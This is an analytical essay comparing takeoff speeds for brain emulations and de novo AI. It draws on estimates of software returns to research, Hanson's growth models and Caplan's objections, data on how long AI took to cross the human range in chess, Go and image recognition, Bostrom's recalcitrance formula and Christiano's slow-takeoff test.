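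Miller argued that a rival with a worse design than the leader's won't be held back by lack of money, because it can borrow as much as it needs if it can expect to make a profit in the end. Shulman accepted this only where lenders trust that courts will enforce the debt and that the government won't seize the technology, and he thought governments would seize it. Even if Miller is right about money, a loan doesn't give the rival the leader's knowledge, and with b well above 1 the rival may not have time to catch up by spending.

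Knowledge might leak to the rival, which Hanson thought very likely. He pointed out that humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because almost nothing humans learned could pass to chimpanzees, whereas farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because others could copy their methods. If everything the leader discovers becomes public after three months and b is 2, the rival's emulations are only about 13 times cheaper when the leader's have become a thousand times cheaper. But if a thousandfold gain is the limit, the rival reaches it three months later and the software lead disappears. The leader keeps only what it did in those three months with almost eighty times as many researchers.

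Hanson also cited the case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who planned in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing, email and linked documents, decades before most people used them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements that normally come from a large community of builders and users.

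The case is good evidence against expecting much from a small team with a clever plan. It is weaker evidence against Shulman, whose project is large. If each of a million emulated engineers finds one small improvement a year, the project has its own community of builders, though it still lacks outside customers to report what doesn't work. Another difference is that Engelbart's tools made his researchers somewhat more productive but didn't create new ones. Yudkowsky thought this difference explained most of the failure. He cared most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

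### Estimates from research on AI

Nobody can measure b for emulations, because there aren't any. But economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate the same quantity for de novo AI. They want to know whether AI systems that do AI research would improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the quantity r and define it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is the same as b in the formula above, and an explosion again requires a value above 1.

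They estimate r from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research grew. For algorithms in general, the median improvement in efficiency was about 28% a year. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 28/7, or 4. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, which used more careful statistics.

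| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition among these fields. They then raise the figure to a best guess of 1 to 4, because it leaves out improvements made after training and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. However, researchers made all these gains while their computers were also improving, and better hardware may have let them find algorithms that nobody could have tested before. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where hardware stands still.

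Those are the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, where a thousandfold gain took two thousand years or less than a year. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether there would be an explosion, though Eth and Davidson think one is at least fairly likely. They also show that progress can be very fast without one. A value of r below 1 guarantees that progress eventually slows. But if AI researchers first double the quality of their software in a month and r is 0.7, the software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, even though each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

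The main criticism is that computing power for experiments would run short. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They applied two models to the same data and got opposite answers. In the basic model, more researchers can make up for it, so a company with millions of AI researchers could keep making progress with the chips it had. The second model accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to test the best systems. In that model, more researchers can't make up for the shortage of chips, which would hold research back.

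*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power for training and any research tasks that still need people. If a company's computing power for running AI researchers grows much faster than its human staff, each increase in that computing power contributes less to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that existing estimates depend on weak data and badly specified models, and that running experiments would teach us more than reanalysing the past. This seems right, especially because a small error in r matters so much when r is near 1.

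### Whether the estimates carry over to emulations

Some of the obstacles that worry AI researchers would be smaller for emulations. Eth and Davidson point out that companies may have to spend months training each new AI system, which would slow the feedback loop. Engineers who find a way to model a neuron with less computation don't have to retrain anyone. They can apply the new model to the existing scan and start testing whether the emulated person is still sane.

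Emulations would also need less human help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do at first. Better technology helps in two ways, by letting each chip do more research and by shrinking the share of tasks that need people. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of people for the remaining ones can hold up the whole project. An emulated engineer can do all the desk work of a human engineer from her first day, so better technology helps her only in the first way. People or robots would still have to do the laboratory work.

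These numbers probably don't apply to emulations. Much of the progress in image recognition came from programmers replacing the whole design with a different one. An emulation's engineers have to preserve the person being emulated, so once they have removed the unnecessary detail, it will be much harder to reduce the computation further.

So e(s) for emulations is unlikely to follow one value of b, and might be very steep at first and then almost flat. If the first emulation runs at level 5 and level 4 turns out to be enough, the processing it needs falls ten-thousandfold, which means it halves more than thirteen times. If the engineers achieved this while doubling the project's total research, b would be about 13 for that period, far above any estimate for AI. It might then drop well below 1. Hanson's forecast of several easy orders of magnitude followed by hard ones has this shape, and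 it implies a brief explosion even though he didn't expect one project to dominate.

Memory would limit what the explosion achieved. On the Roadmap's figures, going from level 5 to level 4 cuts the memory an emulation needs by only a fifth, so a project whose memory was already full could run only 25% more researchers. It would have to use the rest of the processing gain to run them faster, and the links between its chips might allow only a small part of the ten-thousandfold increase. For a project short of memory, b could be close to zero while processing costs were falling sharply.

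The estimate for hardware research carries over to emulations almost unchanged, because cheaper chips help them as much as any other software. Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson in which the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research, and about five times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be too high. Emulated engineers who had run out of ways to reduce the computing they need could therefore turn to chip design, where the returns have been much better, but they would have to wait for factories to be built. They could also work on de novo AI, which needs no new factories to get started and is what the estimates of 0.5 to 2 were originally about.

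## How fast an economy of emulated workers would grow

A factory can turn out another thousand lorries within weeks, but their drivers take about twenty years to raise and train. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk on the economics of emulation, Hanson (2012) explained that this holds back growth because extra machines soon add little output without extra people to use them. Someone with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than someone with 500. If factories could make workers too, output could double as fast as they could double the number of machines and workers.

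Emulated workers would have a large economic effect because wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, as Hanson noted in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). By contrast, he thought even radical nanotechnology would mainly make equipment cheaper for manufacturers, who produce less than a tenth of American output.

### Reinvesting an emulation's earnings

Suppose an emulated accountant and the computer she runs on together cost $100,000. She earns $200,000 a year after running costs, and her owner spends all of it on more copies. Each dollar invested then brings in two dollars a year, so the number of copies doubles every (ln 2)/2 years, or about four months. Starting from one copy, the owner would have about a thousand after three and a half years and a million after seven.

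Few investors today reinvest everything they earn. In *Is a singularity just around the corner*, Hanson (1998) argued that this would matter less if returns were much higher. Growth depends on how willing people are to wait for their money when returns are ordinary, but on how much wealth the world has to invest when returns are very high. Even if the accountant's owner spent half the earnings on himself, the copies would double every eight months.

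But the copies can't keep earning $200,000 each. Demand for accounting doesn't double every four months, so they have to lower their fees or move into other work, where they also compete with each other. If net earnings fell to $20,000, the doubling time would rise to three and a half years, and at $5,000 it would be about fourteen years. If earnings halved each time the number of copies grew tenfold, the first tenfold increase would take 20 months, the second 40 and the third 80.

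In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will fall a long way, to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting and powering the hardware, once firms have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. The owner of the only good scan of an accountant could charge more, but only by limiting the number of copies, which would also slow growth.

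Cheaper computers can offset the effect of falling wages on growth. Growth depends on a worker's yearly net earnings divided by the price of another worker, so if both halve, the doubling time stays the same. An emulation economy can therefore keep growing fast while wages collapse, as long as hardware gets cheaper at least as quickly.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), worked out how these forces balance in a whole economy. In his simplest model, output is

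Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson set α to 0.25, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.02. They add up to less than 1, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%.

Before machines can do human jobs, L grows only as fast as the human population. Afterwards, anyone can add a worker for the price of a computer. If general technology improves at rate a and computer prices fall at rate c, the economy settles at a growth rate of

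g = [a + (α + γ)c] / (1 − α − β − γ).

Hanson assumed that a was 1% a year and that computer prices halved every two years, which makes c about 35%. Growth is then 45% a year, or 57% with compounding, and output doubles every 18 months. With the same figures and a human workforce growing at 1.5% a year, output doubles every 16 years.

The number of machine workers would grow even faster than output, doubling about every ten months, so each worker's pay would halve every two years. Human wages would fall with it, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. People who owned a constant share of the world's capital would still get richer very quickly.

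The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Hanson calculated the first three rows, and the last two come from applying his formula to slower progress in computing.

| Assumption | Output doubles in |
|---|---|
| Hanson's main case | 18 months |
| All three exponents 20% higher | Less than 6 months |
| A fifth of human work still needs people | 27 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 34 months |
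| Computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

Copying workers adds little to growth by itself in this model. If computers stop getting cheaper, an economy full of emulations grows about as fast as ours does now. Hanson suggested something similar in his IEEE Spectrum article. He estimated that making and retiring workers as needed could "easily double or quadruple growth rates", and relied on cheaper computers and faster innovation for the rest of the increase. Growth could therefore be much slower than he forecast if the price of computing stops falling, as Sandberg once assumed.

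The exponents matter because raising them by 20% brings their sum close to 1, so extra inputs lose hardly any of their value as the economy grows. Economists can't measure the exponents for an economy that doesn't exist, and a modest error in them changes the doubling time by a factor of three.

Hanson called his estimates conservative because technology in the model doesn't improve faster when the economy grows faster. He also tried a version in which technology improves with use. There, moving about 4% of human work to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more made growth accelerate without limit. Computers have probably taken over more work than that since 1998 without speeding up growth like that, so this version looks far too sensitive to automation.

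One of his assumptions isn't conservative. In the model, capital never wears out and firms can produce any kind of it instantly, so nobody has to wait for a chip factory to be built.

### Extrapolating from farming and industry

Hanson's other forecast comes from economic history. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered. The farming population then doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. The change to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the change to industry made it about 60 times faster again. If the next change sped up growth by a similar factor, he wrote, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

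Dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 actually gives three weeks and three months. The shorter range makes more sense if one starts from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In Hanson's preferred fit, the Industrial Revolution is still under way and the doubling time will eventually fall to 6.3 years. Applying the three earlier jumps in growth to that figure gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Only two of those jumps were from one human economy to another. The oldest was from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population.

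Hanson called the estimate "remarkably precise", but its precision depends on his choice of curve. Another curve in the same paper fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and implies doubling times anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson's paper on his growth model cited an earlier version of this analysis, which had a median forecast of a doubling time of one to two years, beginning around 2025. In 2026 world output still grows by only a few per cent a year.

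The preferred curve has predicted growth poorly so far. It implies that world output should have been doubling about every 13 years early this century, but output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to figures from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Hanson ran a similar test using only the data up to 1900. The preferred curve predicted a 22-fold increase in output by 2000, and the other curve predicted a 35-fold increase. The actual increase was 37-fold. He concluded that the method was less reliable for predicting when growth would change than how fast it would become. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and much faster mode of growth.

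Some people think the same history shows growth speeding up gradually, without separate modes, so there is no typical jump to project into the future. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. Hanson had tested a simple curve of this gradual kind, a hyperbola, but it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and predicted infinite output in 2004.

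Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* found it "a bit hard to swallow" that the next jump in growth rates would match the earlier ones. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* complained that nobody had explained when this kind of extrapolation is legitimate. Both complaints seem fair. Two or three jumps are enough to show that growth rates can change enormously, but too few to show how large the next change would be or that emulation would cause it.

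### Caplan's objections to monthly doubling

For *The Age of Em*, Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month. He based this on the historical pattern and on an estimate of how fast factories could copy themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in about a week if other machines made the remaining parts as quickly, or in five weeks if those parts took ten times as long.

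In a 2016 review of the book for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called this forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He granted that the printer argument had some superficial appeal, but thought hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth. Zoning rules alone could slow it, as could shortages of natural resources or good locations, and any essential task that emulations did badly would have to wait for biological people. He gave the historical argument no weight because, in his view, almost all fantastic claims are false. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, and in a second Econlib post he wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI.

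Slow construction is probably the most serious of these problems. If new hardware arrived two years after the accountant's owner paid for it, her copies would double every 14 months instead of every four. At Hanson's pace of one doubling a month, a chip factory that took two years to build would open in an economy almost 17 million times larger than when construction began. Firms would therefore have to build everything important within weeks, including the most complicated factories. Hanson expects quick modular construction and less durable equipment, but a printer that makes half its own parts is weak evidence that a chip factory could do the same.

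Energy would run short too. Sunlight brings several thousand times as much power to the Earth's surface as people use. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would match that sunlight in about a year. Emulations could delay this by using energy more efficiently, but growth at this rate still looks short-lived. Hanson may agree, since *A Post-Em-Era Hint* suggests that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time.

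Regulation would have to be nearly worldwide to prevent rapid growth. If a region with 1% of world output doubled its output every month, it would overtake everyone else in about seven months. Caplan expected Hanson to answer that emulations would go wherever the rules were most favourable. He replied that even the friendliest governments impose many obstacles, especially on a technology that threatens the people in power. Other countries could also refuse to sell such a region the chips it needed.

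Yudkowsky, commenting on Caplan's second post, asked which bottleneck could not double within a year however far technology advanced. He had in mind molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom. Duckweed offers some support, since it can double in a few days using little more than sunlight, water and minerals. But molecular nanotechnology wouldn't arrive with the first emulations. Caplan's bottlenecks are good reasons to doubt monthly doubling soon after emulation arrives, but they don't justify the word "never", because he doesn't estimate how much any of them would slow growth, or for how long.

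The economist Kling (2008) explained that monthly doubling means producing twice as much real output each month as the month before. Hanson told one of Caplan's readers that this output would mostly be what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Most biological people might therefore see new data centres and power stations long before the growth made their own lives more comfortable.

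### Work that only people can do

Some jobs might stay with people even if emulations could do them. *AGI Scenarios*, an economic model of the approach to full automation, gives some of the tasks of priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. How much this would slow growth depends on whether extra machine work can make up for a shortage of human work.

In Hanson's model, plenty of work on one task can always make up, at least partly, for a shortage of work on another, so leaving a fifth of human work to people only lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27. *AGI Scenarios* instead treats tasks as what economists call gross complements, meaning that plenty of one does little to relieve a shortage of another. For example, a million emulated architects can't get more buildings built if a human official has to approve every plan.

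The difference can be enormous. Let H be the amount of human work and M the amount of machine work, both starting at 1, and let output be

Y = 1 / (0.05/H + 0.95/M).

If H stays the same, output can rise at most twentyfold, however large M becomes. That is a little over four doublings, and as output nears that limit, more emulations would add almost nothing.

Emulations should suffer less from this problem, because they can do any desk job that a person can. Only the law or public preference would keep the official's job human. Governments would face constant pressure to change the law, because each reserved job would hold back an economy that grew larger every year.

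Growth can speed up well before machines do everything. *AGI Scenarios* finds that automation can change wages and output dramatically while people still do some of the tasks. In another version of his 1998 model, Hanson let machines take over one type of job after another. He assumed that, with jobs ranked by people's advantage over machines, the advantage was three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it was a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, if output per person also grew by an average of 22% a year.

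More recent work on AI gives a similar figure. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a model by Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author on the software intelligence explosion. The model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that it will become significantly superhuman within another year. But companies could take much longer to reorganise so that AI actually does those jobs.

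Economists often call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. The next table compares that threshold with Hanson's forecasts.

| Forecast or benchmark | Output doubles in | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual growth, 2000 to 2019 | 19 years | 4% |
| Explosive growth | 2.6 years | 30% |
| Hanson's 1998 model, main case | 18 months | 57% |
| *The Age of Em* | 1 month | About 4,000-fold |
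| Fastest pace in the 2008 article | 1 week | About 4.5 quadrillion-fold |

Someone can reject monthly doubling and still expect explosive growth. In Hanson's model, the economy grows roughly ten times as fast as today's. The monthly doubling in his book is about eighteen times that rate. The model is a reasonable guide to what cheap workers could do if construction kept up, but monthly doubling would require factories unlike any that exist.

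### A year when the economy doubles monthly

When Hanson said in 2011 that a year is a long time in such an economy, he was measuring time in economic doublings instead of years. A firm a month behind its rivals there would be as far behind as a firm fifteen years behind today, because each lag is one doubling. A project that took a year to outgrow the rest of the world would look explosive by our standards, but its rivals would have twelve doublings in which to catch up. This is one reason to think fast growth needn't bring a local takeoff.

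Such an economy might seem quite stable to fast emulations. A month lasts 83 subjective years at a thousand times human speed, so output that doubles monthly would double about once in a human lifetime. Hanson said in his 2012 talk that even an economy that doubled every week might seem to the fastest minds to double only once in a thousand years. He doesn't expect speed itself to add much to growth, since a faster emulation costs proportionately more to run.

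Biological people would not have that comfort. Output would grow about 500-fold between a child's conception and birth. If a government spent six months consulting on a new tax, the economy would be 64 times as large by the end of the consultation as at the start.

An audience member asked whether such growth might tear society apart, and Hanson replied that a society can grow only as fast as it can handle change. This is persuasive when the people who have to adapt also produce the output. In his scenario, however, biological people would produce very little, so the economy could keep growing even if they were overwhelmed.

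Hanson hoped that people would live comfortably on their investments. If returns kept pace with the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. But someone who lost her wages and had no investments might need help within weeks from a government that still took months to act.

### Whether growth separates emulations from AI

Hanson announced his model in 1998 in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, where he described machine intelligence as "uploads or AIs". His equations don't depend on how a worker's mind was made. De novo AI accountants that cost and earned the same as the emulated ones would also double in number every four months. Neither kind of worker has to become more intelligent. Emulations that never exceeded human ability could still bring explosive growth, so premise 2 gives no protection against it.

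Differences in cost could make emulations and de novo AI grow at different rates. If a de novo accountant needed a tenth of the hardware and therefore cost $10,000, but still earned $200,000 a year, the number of copies would at first double in less than two weeks. Bostrom says that brains are probably an inefficient way to use a computer, which is a reason to expect slower growth from emulations. De novo AI's advantage would shrink as wages fell, and a company with cheaper workers would still have to wait for factories.

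Emulations might also change the job market more abruptly. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compared human tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea that floods the lowest ground first. Emulations would have the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so most jobs would sit at nearly the same height. Once running an emulation cost slightly less than hiring a person, employers could replace people in most of those jobs at about the same time. An AI that was excellent at some tasks and poor at others would replace workers more gradually, giving them and governments longer to adjust.

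Hanson's forecasts of an emulation economy also assume that emulations arrive before human-level AI. In *The Age of Em*, he expected AI designed from scratch to be less than halfway to human-level ability when the first emulations appeared, leaving a long period in which employers would want emulated workers. But companies already pay for AI that writes software, so by the time emulations arrive, AI may have taken many of the jobs they could do and pushed down the wages they could earn.

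## Why de novo AI was expected to jump past the human range

Premise 4 of the argument for a slower takeoff is that de novo AI, unlike an emulation, may pass through the human range in a jump. Its developers might spend decades on programs that are worse than any accountant and then, within a few months, have one that is better than every accountant. Some people expected a jump because they thought the human range was very narrow, others because they thought the first design that really worked would be far better than anything before it, and Yudkowsky expected one for both reasons.

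### How narrow the human range is

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasted two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His preferred scale extends far beyond Einstein, and places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. He puts the two people close together because their brains have the same parts, with at most minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a noticeably different design.

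When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky thinks intelligence can go far above Einstein's because human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over food, and are badly suited to physics. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even with trillions of synapses firing.

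If he is right, AI could pass through the human range quickly without its growth rate increasing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It would reach about 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. People would see six years of fairly useless machines and then, within a year, one smarter than any human.

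The example needs a scale that can rank both a mouse and Einstein, and there may not be one. IQ can't really serve as that scale, because a score only compares a person with other people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds can be ordered along a line. A calculator is far better than Einstein at arithmetic and far worse than a mouse at finding food. An AI with abilities this uneven might cross the human range in different decades for different tasks, and there might never be a single moment when it overtakes us.

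AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* questions whether similar brains imply similar abilities. The fastest runners have almost the same kind of body as everyone else, yet they run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Mental performance also varies widely. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study by Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

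AI Impacts doesn't conclude from this that AI will cross the range slowly. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether brains were easy or hard to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, whether or not the machine is easy to improve. So we can't infer from the similarity of people's brains or the spread of their scores how long developers would need to get from a poor performer to an excellent one.

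The human range might still be narrow for tasks that our brains evolved to do. People may differ so much at chess or long multiplication because some are better than others at repurposing a brain that evolved for something else. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tests this idea against driving, which relies on recognising objects and moving among them. It reports the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. That suggests the range is wide even for driving, though it is an impression about one technology.

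### How long machines took to cross it

The history of AI gives more direct evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program played at about the level of a human beginner (a rating of 800), to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, a higher rating than any person had achieved by 2020. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall.

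Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range. A player rated 43 points above an opponent can expect to score about 56%, so each year's best program was only slightly better than the last. From 2006 to 2020, the best programs gained about 47 points a year. The early ratings are unreliable, but there is no sign in these figures that the rate of progress changed much when programs overtook the best players.

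Other games took decades too. Grace (2020) finds that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 and reached the top in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's highest-ranked player (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). For draughts, AI Impacts counts from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 to Chinook's drawn games against the world champion in 1994 (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) counts from the game's release to a win over a strong professional, who was not the world's best player. A later project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, covers Limit Hold'em poker.

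AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test that allows five guesses at what each picture shows. Five untrained people got a median of 81% right, and a practised one got about 95%. AlexNet beat the untrained people in 2012, and another network beat the practised one in 2015.

| Task | Years from first attempt to the bottom of the range | Years from the bottom to the top |
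|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | 49 |
| English draughts | About 4 | 38 |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 20 |
| Limit Hold'em poker | Over 14, to above-average play | 18, from above-average play |
| Recognising pictures | Over 14 | 3 |

If the human range were narrow, machines should spend a long time below it and very little time inside it. Image recognition fits this pattern well. Chess is the opposite, since the first complete chess program already played like a beginner and its successors stayed within the human range for half a century.

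The difference partly reflects how much people practise. Millions of people play chess and some devote their lives to it, so the range of skill is very wide. Hardly anyone trains to sort pictures into a thousand categories, and if people did, the best might score much higher than 95%. The choice of milestones also matters. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts four years for the picture test because it starts at roughly twice the human error rate and stops at half the human rate.

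A machine can also enter the human range near the top and then take a long time to leave. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes programs that look for this eye disease in photographs. The first, in 1996, found 88% of cases, while eye specialists found 82% on average. But it wrongly flagged about 17% of healthy eyes, compared with the specialists' 5%. No program matched the specialists on both measures until 2016. Johnson gives this interval as about ten years, though the dates are twenty years apart.

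The money and effort behind a project also matter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has become the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, said in 2021 that people had invested very little in Go programs before DeepMind took an interest. He guessed that DeepMind's programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Grace reports that the October 2017 version of DeepMind's program could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a margin of about 360 points on the rating scale used for chess. Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so DeepMind made almost two years of ordinary progress in five months. Go programs therefore spent decades in the human range and still made something like a jump at the end.

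DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat the best humans within hours by playing against itself. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* doesn't count this as a fast crossing, because programs as weak as human beginners had existed for decades. That is reasonable for measuring how much notice people got. But according to the discussion, AlphaZero's training time may be more relevant to a new kind of AI. If a system learned an important skill from scratch in hours, and no weaker program had ever had that skill, people would get only those hours of notice.

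Most of these cases are games with fixed rules, as AI Impacts warns, and none of the programs did research to improve itself. If future systems do, they may cross the human range much faster than these programs did.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's rule that improvement equals effort divided by recalcitrance is meant to cover that case. In symbols, it is

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the quality-weighted effort and R is recalcitrance. If a laboratory supplies 10 units of effort a year and each extra point of intelligence takes 2 units, the system gains 5 points a year.

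According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects more effort to go into improving a system once it reaches human level, because success attracts investors and the system can help with the work. He calls the point at which the system drives most of its own improvement the crossover. After that, the optimization power applied to the system grows with its intelligence. If the two are proportional and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and a system growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year doubles in intelligence about every eight months. If each step instead gets harder in proportion to the system's intelligence, growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

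The formula is true by definition, as Grace notes, so the forecast depends on what happens to recalcitrance. Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low near human level. A program might lack only one key idea. A system that could read well and fast might learn a great deal by reading the whole internet. Its owners could make it much larger by buying more hardware. People might also overestimate how hard it is to improve less capable programs, because those programs all look equally stupid to them. He thought a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, was more likely than one lasting decades.

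Grace thinks developers would already have used up most of these easy gains. She asks why a system that reads very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. Language models are now evidence for her point about reading, because developers trained them on enormous amounts of online text while the models were still poor at most human work. Developers also have every reason to buy more hardware as soon as it helps. One reader suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so that the ability arrives suddenly, but admitted that this doesn't explain why it would be sudden.

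She also doubts that the crossover comes soon after human level. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of it, so the company's next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. A product has to do a large part of its maker's work before this feedback matters. More effort may not bring much faster progress either. Rich countries sharply increased their funding for renewable energy around 1980, and Grace found surprisingly little sign of this in measures of the technology's progress.

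The formula also supports premise 4 less than it seems to, because Bostrom applies it to emulations too. He thinks their recalcitrance would probably fall once the first human emulation worked, since engineers could then improve it by editing software instead of scanning more brains. He expects diminishing returns eventually. If recalcitrance fell far enough, emulations would also go through a period of rapid improvement soon after reaching human level.

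### Whether the first working design comes far ahead

Among Bostrom's reasons, a missing key idea would most clearly cause a jump, and Yudkowsky relies heavily on it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his argument that the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, not by enlarging one that had failed. Similarly, the Hiroshima bomb was not a larger version of an ordinary bomb. On this view, developers might produce useful specialised programs for decades before somebody discovered how to make a machine truly intelligent.

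His favourite evidence is our own species. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed relatively little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. The second took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though this comparison deserves little weight.

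Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make them much better at both. The essay compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales jump from almost nothing to millions once it opens one. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy improvement for long.

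Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear power stations either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain was general enough for nuclear physics. Christiano's reply seems strong for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but weaker if generality comes from some feature of a mind that nobody knows how to look for.

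Hanson doubted that one idea could be worth so much. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools all help improve each other. The company keeps the best versions secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but Hanson thought bursts of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in history had greatly changed the growth of the world economy. Since practical tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, he asked why a small team of self-improving AIs was any more plausible than UberTool.

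Yudkowsky said the company would need an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains. If its invention honestly looked much bigger than farming, he saw no reason why its effects shouldn't be at least as big as farming's. The disagreement is then about whether an AI project could recognise such an invention before it had worked.

Hanson also expected an economy that doubles every month, so his argument is mainly evidence against a local takeoff, and much less against a fast one.

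### Christiano's test

Christiano's central claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already change the world. To make this testable, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

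Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times faster than today. Even a takeoff that counts as slow under the test can be very quick. Suppose the world economy grows by 5% one year, then 10%, 25% and 45%, and then doubles in the fifth year. Output has doubled over the first four years, so this takeoff counts as slow. If growth stays at 4% for four years and output then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff counts as fast. A government would have very little time to adapt in either case, though in the slow one it would see unusual growth by the third year.

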